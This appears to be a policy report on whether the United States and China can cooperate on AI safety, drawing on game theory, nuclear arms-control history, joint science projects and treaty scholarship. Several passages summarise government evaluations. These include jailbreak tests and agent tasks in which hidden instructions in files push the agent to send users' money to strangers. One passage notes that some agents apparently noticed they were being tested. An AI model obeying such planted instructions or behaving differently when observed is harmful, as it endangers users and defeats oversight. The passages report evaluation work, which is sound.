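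Cooperation can also fail because leaders don't notice that they share a stake. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that the danger of nuclear war became vivid enough for serious arms control only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that no recent crisis has had that effect on the United States, China and Russia. The AI talks of 2026 fit this account on a smaller scale, since they followed the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. But Weisiger doubts that near misses reliably change minds. Soviet officials may have seen Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, as preparation for an attack, yet it is unclear whether such incidents made governments much more willing to negotiate.

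Two leading governments can watch each other more easily than twenty can, which helps cooperation on AI. It helps less if one careless developer anywhere can cause the disaster, because then every developer has to hold back. Suppose, as in the stag hunt above, that a government holds back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that everyone else will. Suppose also that each other party will hold back with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest. With one other party, the government is 90% confident, which is well above the threshold. With four, the chance that all of them hold back is about 66%, just under the threshold. An agreement between Washington and Beijing that left out third countries, or companies that neither government controlled, could fail in this way even if both governments kept their word.

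Axelrod and Keohane add that perceptions are often decisive and that governments bargain over several issues at once. How those issues connect partly determines whether governments can reward and punish each other effectively. Because trade officials run the American and Chinese AI talks, each side could answer a broken AI promise with a tariff, a much more usable threat than building more dangerous AI. But this also means a quarrel over tariffs could end cooperation on AI.

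### Why a long future can delay agreement

Before governments can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one. Fearon's main contribution is to model these two stages together. In his model, two states can implement either of two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. They hold out until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. They then enter a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either state can cheat on the chosen deal.

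When states care more about the distant future, a deal is easier to enforce because each side has more to lose by cheating. But it is harder to reach, because a better deal is worth more to states that will live with it longer, and a year's delay matters less.

In one of Fearon's examples, a state values its preferred deal 20% more than the other deal, measured against having no agreement. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, the slowest equilibrium has an expected delay of one year and a 63% chance of agreement within that year. If they discount it by only 5%, the same formula gives an expected delay of two years and a 39% chance of agreement within the first. The expected delay therefore doubles when leaders are more patient, although the usual theory treats patience as good for cooperation. This result is least certain when the parties can split the difference, because, as Fearon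 concedes, some bargaining models with many possible compromises predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays.

A limit on AI development would be hard both to negotiate and to enforce. The United States would probably hold out for a freeze at present levels, and China for a limit that let it catch up first. Fearon finds that lopsided deals are also harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. A deal the stronger party wins by holding out may therefore not last.

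Fearon also explains why governments sign vague agreements. If they expect nobody could monitor or enforce a deal, they have no reason to bargain hard over its terms. They may avoid the subject, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or make loose commitments for political reasons. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI fits the last description rather well. The slow work on the incident channel is harder to interpret. Officials may be avoiding a commitment, or arguing over the definition of an incident because they expect it to bind them.

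Visible eagerness can also weaken a negotiator. Weisiger points out that a government that seems to want arms control badly invites its rival to demand concessions on something else. The more American officials stress a hotline's importance, the more strongly a Chinese refusal to answer signals resolve. Likewise, if Washington treats the AI incident channel as essential, Beijing gains something by suspending it during a dispute over Taiwan or chips.

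### Whether it matters who gains more

In all these calculations, each government cares only about its own payoff. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states also watch what their partners get, because a partner may later become an enemy. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco held that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement that brings it large gains if it believes its partners are gaining more.

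Suppose that each government in the stag hunt subtracts some fraction k of its rival's payoff from its own. Joint restraint is then worth 4 − 4k to each, while racing against a restrained rival is still worth 3, because the rival gets nothing. Once k exceeds a quarter, racing beats restraint whatever the rival does, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. If k reaches 1, each side values only its lead, and joint restraint is worth no more than joint racing. In this example, a moderate concern with relative position turns a problem of assurance into one of enforcement, even though both sides gain equally from cooperating.

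Duncan Snidal replied that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. Between two rivals, one side's relative gain is the other's relative loss, but when there are many states, one that refuses to cooperate may fall behind all those that do. Grieco answered in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument.

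Fearon argues that a true relative-gains problem exists only when a state fears that its partner will later use the gains against it, by military or economic force, and the partner cannot credibly promise not to. Hard bargaining over shares does not by itself prove this fear, and Fearon found little evidence of it in the trade negotiations between the United States and Europe that Grieco had studied.

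The United States and China fit Grieco's argument much better. Snidal replied that relative gains matter less when there are many states, but most of that reassurance is lost when only two lead in AI, and the technology has obvious military uses. American officials defend the chip controls in terms close to Grieco's. But k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, can vary by subject. A warning that an AI agent has escaped from a test gives the recipient little it could turn into a weapon, so relative gains are a weak objection to exchanging accident reports. They are a serious objection to pooling advanced research, because shared computing power could strengthen the recipient's military for years.

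### A race in which openness can be dangerous

Real developers can trade some safety for some speed, rather than choosing only between restraint and racing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this choice. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state's capability is drawn at random from a known range, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A state's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety.

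The winner deploys the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is enmity, meaning how much the state minds losing. At η = 1, a state considers its rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The chance of winning depends on the performance gap and on a quantity m that Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, so luck matters most. The same lead gives a 65% chance when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. The researchers find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

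The more surprising result from Emery-Xu and colleagues is that openness about capabilities can make states either safer or less safe. When states know each other's capabilities, one that is far behind has little reason to gamble, and the leader can be careful. But if the two are closely matched, both cut safety sharply. When capabilities are secret, a weak state doesn't know how strong its rival is and may take risks that openness would have discouraged. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it.

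In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 produces a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.09 produces a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance. The risk is highest when two hostile rivals are evenly matched and know each other's capabilities.

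Accident reports between Washington and Beijing would reveal faults, but exchanging test results on unreleased models, which Bessent suggested in November, could also reveal how close the two countries are in the race. If the race is decisive, that knowledge might make both less careful. The model does not show that inspections would have the same effect, because Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements out of it. They list this among its limits, along with the assumption that decisiveness stays fixed during the race.

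Some AI safety work, such as training on human feedback, also makes models more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to do it even in a close race. The assumption that safety always slows developers down is therefore too strict for AI, though it fits better when a developer has to delay a release for tests or withhold a dangerous ability.

The basic model is also too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests endanger everyone as well, both states spend less on safety, because each bears the full cost of its own safety spending but shares the benefit. This version is closer to AI, where developers that are behind also release powerful models.

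The historical cases offer only loose support. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American missile build-up after 1957, when Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a false belief about a rival can drive an arms race, but it is evidence of how many missiles the Americans built, not how carefully they built them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed their explanation between drafts. In the August 2023 manuscript, they wrote that Soviet leaders went slowly because they knew they were ahead, but in the published article they present Khrushchev's boasts as a failed attempt to discourage the Americans.

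The atomic bomb is a closer fit. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at about the same time, and the two causes cannot be separated in this case.

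Whether a clear lead is safe may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of the paper, report that a larger gap increases the danger when hostility is high. A widening American lead would therefore make the race safer only if China could tolerate losing the race.

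### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments care above all about survival and understand what is at stake. They don't defend these assumptions, but try to show that anyone who accepts them should prefer joint restraint.

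On these assumptions, a racing state faces three dangers. The first is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. The second is losing control of the system. Others could keep up with gradual progress, so only a very rapid jump in ability would give a decisive advantage, and a rapid jump leaves the least time to develop controls. The third is that even a system that obeyed its owners would give a small group overwhelming power over its own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a government would not want to race if it were confident that its rival would hold back.

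Their printed payoff table does not match this conclusion. It gives each side 10 for joint restraint and 1 for joint racing, but 2 to a state that restrains alone and 0 to one that races alone. With those numbers, restraint is best whatever the rival does, so neither side needs assurance. The last two figures are probably swapped. If a lone racer gets 2 and a lone restrainer 0, the threshold L/(L + G) is 1/(1 + 8), so restraint is the better choice when the probability that the rival will restrain exceeds one-ninth. This would support their claim that verification could be far from perfect.

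The threshold is low because the reward for joint restraint is set high. Another example in the same paper gives a high threshold. In that example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. A US government that cares only about avoiding the worst outcome, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, would build the system. It would prefer restraint only if it were more than 90% confident that China would hold back. If it put the risk of losing control at 1%, it would need to be more than 99% confident.

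If racing also carried a 30% chance of an equally disastrous war, the first government would need to be only about 63% confident. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous leaders believe their own programme to be. Loss of control featured much less in the Chinese documents of 2024 than in the American ones. The danger of concentrated power may deter leaders even less, because they could be the ones who hold that power.

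The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that states seek only survival. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might value winning alone above joint restraint, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma. It might also expect partial progress towards superintelligence to bring military and economic benefits without the worst dangers. Katzke and Futerman limit their case accordingly, proposing restraint only on the most advanced projects. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

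The trust dilemma thus plausibly describes a race to superintelligence between governments that both fear losing control of it. It describes ordinary competition over AI less well, since a lead there can bring profits and military advantages with much less risk to the winner. Even where the dilemma applies, both sides racing remains a stable outcome, as it does in Gan's model of a negotiated pause. A Chinese leader convinced of the danger would still need evidence that American laboratories had stopped, and an American president would need the same evidence about Chinese laboratories.

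## Do joint projects keep rivals cooperating?

A government needs evidence of what its rival is doing before it can safely hold back, and joint projects are one way to get it. Engineers who share a laboratory or a spacecraft see part of the other side's work and get to know the people who do it. Supporters of joint projects have four explanations of how this might keep governments cooperating. Each implies a different outcome in a political crisis, such as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so past crises can help compare them.

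### Habits, experts, dependence and knowledge

The political theorist David Mitrany gave the oldest explanation in 1943. He wanted governments to set up separate agencies for practical tasks, such as running railways or controlling disease, because he doubted they would ever sign a constitution handing power to a world authority. He expected people to learn the habit of cooperation by practising it. Ernst Haas developed this idea, which political scientists call functionalism, in the 1950s by studying the European Coal and Steel Community. He argued that joint control of one industry creates problems that governments can solve only by jointly managing another, a process he called spillover.

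If Mitrany and Ernst Haas are right, a joint project should make a crisis milder and lead to cooperation in other fields. Western Europe's experience offers some support for this, but its governments were already allies under American protection. Even there, France boycotted the European Community's council for about half a year from 1965 in a dispute over farm funding and voting.

In 1992, Peter Haas and Emanuel Adler gave experts the main role in cooperation between states. Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised specialists who agree on what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. Officials facing an unfamiliar danger turn to these specialists, whose ideas can then enter policy in several countries. Adler traced nuclear arms control to American strategists who argued around 1960 that both superpowers would be safer if neither could destroy the other's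 weapons in a first strike. The strategists persuaded American officials, and Soviet scientists heard the same ideas at unofficial conferences. On this account, experts can keep talking in a crisis after diplomats stop.

Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, agrees that these strategists supplied the thinking behind agreements that restrained the arms race, but describes how they later lost influence without being proved wrong. The treaties of the 1970s provoked a campaign by Americans who believed that the Soviet Union was using arms control to gain superiority, and the 1980 election brought officials with similar views to power. Gallagher concludes that judgements about a rival's intentions are political, even when specialists make them. An expert network may therefore preserve an idea through a crisis, but it cannot make a government adopt it.

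If each side needs something that only the other can supply, a joint project should survive a crisis as long as both would lose more by leaving than by staying. This mutual dependence doesn't require new habits, shared ideas or any other improvement in the relationship.

Joint work can also produce knowledge that a later agreement needs, such as a measurement method that both sides trust. A crisis may stop the work, but both sides keep what they have learned and can use it when relations recover.

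Friendly governments start more joint projects than hostile ones, so a project that coincides with good relations is weak evidence that such projects keep rivals cooperating. Better evidence comes from what happened to existing projects when relations broke down.

### Weapon locks and a joint nuclear test

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the transfer to the shared fear of an accidental war and to the simplicity of the early locks, which American officials could explain without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons. The transfer did not depend on friendship, since the same years brought the Berlin Wall and the Cuban Missile Crisis. It also did not create a continuing project that a later crisis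 could interrupt, because Soviet engineers could build on the idea alone.

RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) puts more weight on personal contact. It argues that earlier dealings between the United States and the Soviet Union helped the transfer succeed, while the lack of such dealings impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. This is some evidence that expert networks help. But American officials refused Pakistan partly because they feared that better locks would encourage it to keep its weapons closer to readiness.

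The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 involved much more joint work. The superpowers had agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Reagan administration rejected the treaty because of doubts about verification, then began negotiating new checks in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

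American officials wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet officials had objected that this would bring Americans close enough to spy on Soviet nuclear secrets, but they dropped their political objections before the experiment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the only remaining question was whether the method was accurate.

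The two governments decided to find out by experiment. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They planned one explosion at each country's test site, which both sides would measure. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The White House declared the American method effective and unintrusive in a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators then completed the new verification rules, and the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September 1990.

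Good relations came before the experiment, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. But the joint measurements showed both sides how accurate the cable was, which goodwill alone could not have done. It is less clear how much the treaty depended on those measurements. Some arms control scientists thought that existing methods were good enough, and that American officials raised verification mainly because they wanted to keep testing. If they were right, the experiment removed an excuse, which can still matter in a legislature. The physicist David Hafemeister, drawing on the ratification of this treaty and two others, concluded that presenting technical issues early leaves less room to politicise them at the end.

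Hafemeister offered this lesson to supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, but early technical work did not save that treaty in the Senate. The United States was the first country to sign it, in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, largely along party lines. It has never entered into force (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*), and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Joint measurement helped in 1990 because both governments already wanted the treaty then under consideration, but it could not make up for the lack of Senate support in 1999.

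### Securing nuclear material

Participants in the 1988 experiment often valued the contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, considered it the key to all their later collaborations. Both men were proud of the work they were recalling, but later events partly support their accounts.

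When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its successor states held thousands of nuclear weapons and large stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium that they could not guard properly. The US Congress began paying for better security under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. American and Russian weapons scientists, some of whom had met during the 1988 experiment, worked together to protect and account for the material. Gallagher writes that many people who had championed treaties decided in the 1990s that such projects could reduce nuclear dangers faster.

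The work continued through NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, both of which damaged relations badly. The main agreement expired in 2013, and the governments replaced it with a narrower one. Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation after it annexed Crimea in 2014. The new fences and alarms stayed, but the Americans could no longer check whether anyone maintained them.

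Two decades of shared work survived some crises but not the worst one. Dependence explains this more than habit does, though habit may have played a part. In the 1990s Russia could not afford to secure its nuclear material and the United States feared that someone would steal it, so each needed the other. By 2013 Russia could pay its own guards and no longer wanted to receive American aid.

American and Chinese nuclear scientists have a similar history. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that scientific cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was eager to learn and the United States led in every nuclear field. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories grew in the 1990s, then stopped at the end of the decade after a congressional committee accused China of stealing weapon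 designs. In 2016 the governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

Experts from the two countries have kept meeting through a bad period, as Peter Haas and Adler would expect. NTI and two Chinese organisations held a dialogue at the same centre in July 2026, part of a series that began in 2018. In a history of these contacts for the American Foreign Service Association, Yanliang Pan argues that steady scientific diplomacy has benefited both countries. That may well be true, but eight years of meetings have not brought the officials back.

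### Three scientific projects after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained cooperation on the International Space Station, at the ITER fusion project and at the physics laboratory CERN. The station and ITER kept their Russian partners, but CERN did not.

The United States supplies much of the International Space Station's electricity, and Russian engines provide most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, so neither country could easily run it alone. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, suggested that without Russia the station might fall on the United States or Europe. Yet the two space agencies agreed that July to carry each other's crew members, and in April 2023 Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028.

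This cooperation did not spread to other space projects. In 2022 the European Space Agency abandoned a joint Mars mission with Russia, which had already chosen to plan a lunar base with China rather than join the American lunar programme. The Americans have also reduced their dependence on Russian engines by using commercial spacecraft to raise the station's orbit in 2022 and 2024. China was never a partner in the station. American law has tightly restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011, and China has built its own station.

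ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It grew out of a 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev, and its members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Each member makes parts of the machine, so if one left, the others would struggle to replace its contribution. A treaty also obliges members to make their construction contributions even if they withdraw. A large Russian magnet coil reached the site in February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The project has lasted, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on course to overtake it.

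CERN, near Geneva, had worked with Soviet physicists since the 1960s, so its cooperation was older than that of either other project. Its council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and let its cooperation agreement with Russia end on 30 November 2024, which affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutes. Despite Ukraine's objections, CERN kept a separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Most of CERN's members were European governments that supported Ukraine, and its experiments could continue without the Russian institutes.

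Mutual dependence fits the three outcomes better than habit does, since habit should have made CERN's ties with Russia among the safest. Legal terms also mattered, because CERN could wait for its agreement to expire. None of the projects visibly helped to restrain the war or repair relations.

The United States and China do not depend on each other in this way for AI safety. Each trains its own models, and the United States controls chip exports to reduce what China can obtain from American suppliers. A joint AI project would therefore have to be worthwhile mainly for the knowledge it produced.

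### Governments that test AI together

Ten governments and government bodies launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to its mission statement (2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

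The network had the same members when it met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports. China has never belonged to the network. The American member has also changed its name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

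Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes an exercise that three members ran just before the network's launch. American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same published tests to Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, more than five points below at least one of the other teams. The three teams shared code and logs and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how their software read the answers. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the American team and 94.8% for the British.

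The gap was larger on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The American team scored the model at 82.7 and the British team at 73.3, because the Americans had put more effort into writing its instructions.

The three teams were allies testing a public model on easy material, and they still got different results. If Washington and Beijing tied an agreement to a test score, such as a threshold above which a developer must stop, an innocent difference in method could look like cheating. The teams resolved their differences by sharing their code and logs, which rivals might refuse to do. The pilot therefore produced the kind of knowledge an agreement would need, much as the 1988 experiment did.

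The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (attempts to override a model's safeguards). A third model graded the answers, and speakers of each language checked the grades. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking. Most results came from a single run, and few people checked the grades in each language.

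The participants did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Singapore ran the platform and built the scoring tools. Kenya checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. Kenya had a larger role in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten new tasks. Rivals would probably each demand a larger role than Kenya had, since neither would trust a result that only the other could reproduce.

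The third exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents. The part led by Singapore used 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so failures harmed nobody.

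The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, but the rates varied widely between languages. The two grader models disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. The pass rates understate the agents' safety because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not complete one. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, which may have changed their behavior.

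Britain's institute led the cybersecurity part, in which British, European and Australian teams ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises. The teams varied one setting at a time to see which affected the results. Raising the randomness of the answers clearly lowered one model's success rate but not the other's, while changing the instructions had no significant effect on either. Governments that want to compare the results of hacking tests would need to agree on such settings beforehand.

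The United States took part in the first exercise but was not listed as a participant in the second or third, although the third used American test software. China did not join any of them. The exercises are good evidence that allies can build common methods, but they provide little evidence about rivals.

Even among allies, joint work depends on political permission. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities considered them secure. The administration reversed this in October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident of access to the latest models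 but admitted that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Because Britain needs American models more than American companies need British testers, it has little protection against losing access.

### A scientific report that includes both rivals

American and Chinese participants have worked together on the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Bucknall and colleagues describe the interim edition of May 2024 as a collaboration between the European Union, the United Nations and 30 countries, including the United States and China. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026, and its advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries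 and international organisations (International AI Safety Report, 2026).

The second edition found, for example, that companies had strengthened safeguards after they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Rivals can join an assessment like this more easily than a test because it reviews existing research, and nobody has to open a model to a foreign government. It can also give both governments the same account of a danger, which they often lacked, according to the 2024 comparison of their documents. But it obliges neither government to do anything, and it cannot settle a question on which the evidence is secret.

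Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. Mitrany would have expected this cooperation to spread to the two governments, but it clearly did not. The number of official talks stayed small, though there might have been even fewer without the scientific contacts.

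### Which AI projects would be least risky?

Bucknall and colleagues looked for kinds of technical work that rivals could share safely. They use "collaboration" for work that parties do together, and "coordination" for agreeing on goals but pursuing them separately. The American and British institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model was collaboration, while a 2024 statement of shared aims by ministers in Seoul was coordination.

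The researchers judged how far the four risks of joint work that sceptics raise applied to each of four areas of research.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to a rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms known facts | Small if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible if inspectors see hardware or security systems | A hidden flaw could let a party fake compliance |
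| Shared protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing methods | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out security topics | Little direct access, but states may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible if others reuse it, though perhaps to little effect | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
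| Evaluation | Mostly indirect | Possible through methods that draw out a model's full ability | High for weapons and hacking, low for bias or false content | Joint tests may give access to models and test systems |

Verification and protocols came out best because work on both can start from shared knowledge. Research on verification can aim to confirm a claim that a government has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, without uncovering anything new. Both sides would also be more likely to trust a checking method they had developed together. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws, but these steps would not guarantee that the methods work.

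These rankings cover only risk, because the researchers did not set out to compare the benefits of each area, and the safest work may not be the most useful. Shared protocols carry little risk partly because they require little joint work, and a protocol for labelling AI-generated images would not help stop a runaway agent. Verification research is a better candidate for a joint project because it could produce something that neither government could credibly produce alone.

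### When safety work makes a rival stronger

RAND's main objection is that a method developed for safety may also improve performance. The clearest example is training on human feedback, which can teach a model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values as readily as American ones. A developer could also take a test that measures whether a model can help with cyberattacks and use it to train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work internally, which aims to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers because their access to advanced chips is restricted.

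Making AI safer could also encourage people to use it more dangerously. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster, and to the American worry about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. If Chinese commanders trusted an AI system more because of American safety research, they might put it in charge of weapons while it was still unreliable. The argument goes too far if applied to every safety measure, since it would also count against making one's own systems reliable. It is more persuasive when applied to methods that make a system seem more reliable than it is.

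One reply is that China has excellent researchers who will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this in part but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. The objection is therefore weak for published techniques and strong for unpublished ones that also make training cheaper.

RAND still recommends that the United States engage with China, starting with subjects such as risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous, partly because contact now may make later cooperation possible. It adds that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it. Bucknall and colleagues largely agree with RAND on shared protocols. The two differ more over technical work, where RAND's caution would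 rule out some projects that Bucknall and colleagues consider manageable.

Anthony De Luca-Baratta, in The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, proposes a more ambitious project, an AI safety institute that both governments would fund. The model is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria that the United States and the Soviet Union helped found in 1972. De Luca-Baratta argues that spying never became a major problem there because the institute did no secret research. The institute survived, but the American government support that was meant to bridge the divide did not last. The Reagan administration stopped funding American membership in the early 1980s, when relations had soured, and a private academy had to take it over.

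A joint institute also seems unlikely in the current political climate. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead.

The 1988 experiment could be a model for a smaller project. It lasted months, needed no permanent institution and answered one question that was holding up an agreement. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit on AI that they could test in this way, but they could run a similarly small test of their incident channel. Technical staff from both countries could separately classify the logs of an invented accident, then check whether they would have sent the same warning.

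## Do formal treaties change what rival states do?

The incident channel rests on promises that neither Washington nor Beijing has a legal duty to keep. Many people who want firmer limits on AI therefore call for a treaty, because they expect governments to keep a legal commitment that they might drop if it were only a declaration. Scholars have debated that expectation for more than thirty years, and the record of treaties between rivals includes evidence for both sides.

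### What a treaty adds to a promise

Agreements between states range from soft law to hard law. An agreement is harder if it creates a legal duty, is precisely worded, and lets an outside body interpret it and settle disputes. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements are hard in all three respects, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is soft in all three, and most arms control falls in between. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 set precise and binding limits on American and Soviet missile defences, but left complaints to a commission of the two governments.

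A treaty normally needs ratification, the formal step by which a state accepts it as law. In the United States this takes two-thirds of the Senate. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, note that American presidents conclude most international agreements without that vote, usually with authority from Congress, and that these are also treaties under international law. An AI treaty with China could take either form. The Senate route is slow and can fail, as it did with the nuclear test ban in 1999, but a president who spends months winning 67 votes gives a rival some evidence of serious intent. Senate approval offers less protection against withdrawal by a later president, as when George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate.

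Ratification also gives the other side more ways to respond to a breach. If China stopped answering the incident channel today, American officials could only complain. Under a treaty, they could call the silence illegal, lawfully suspend their own duties in return, and cite the breach whenever China sought an agreement with another country. It is uncertain how much the threat to a government's reputation deters a breach, since the government can usually argue that its reasons were exceptional and don't affect its other promises.

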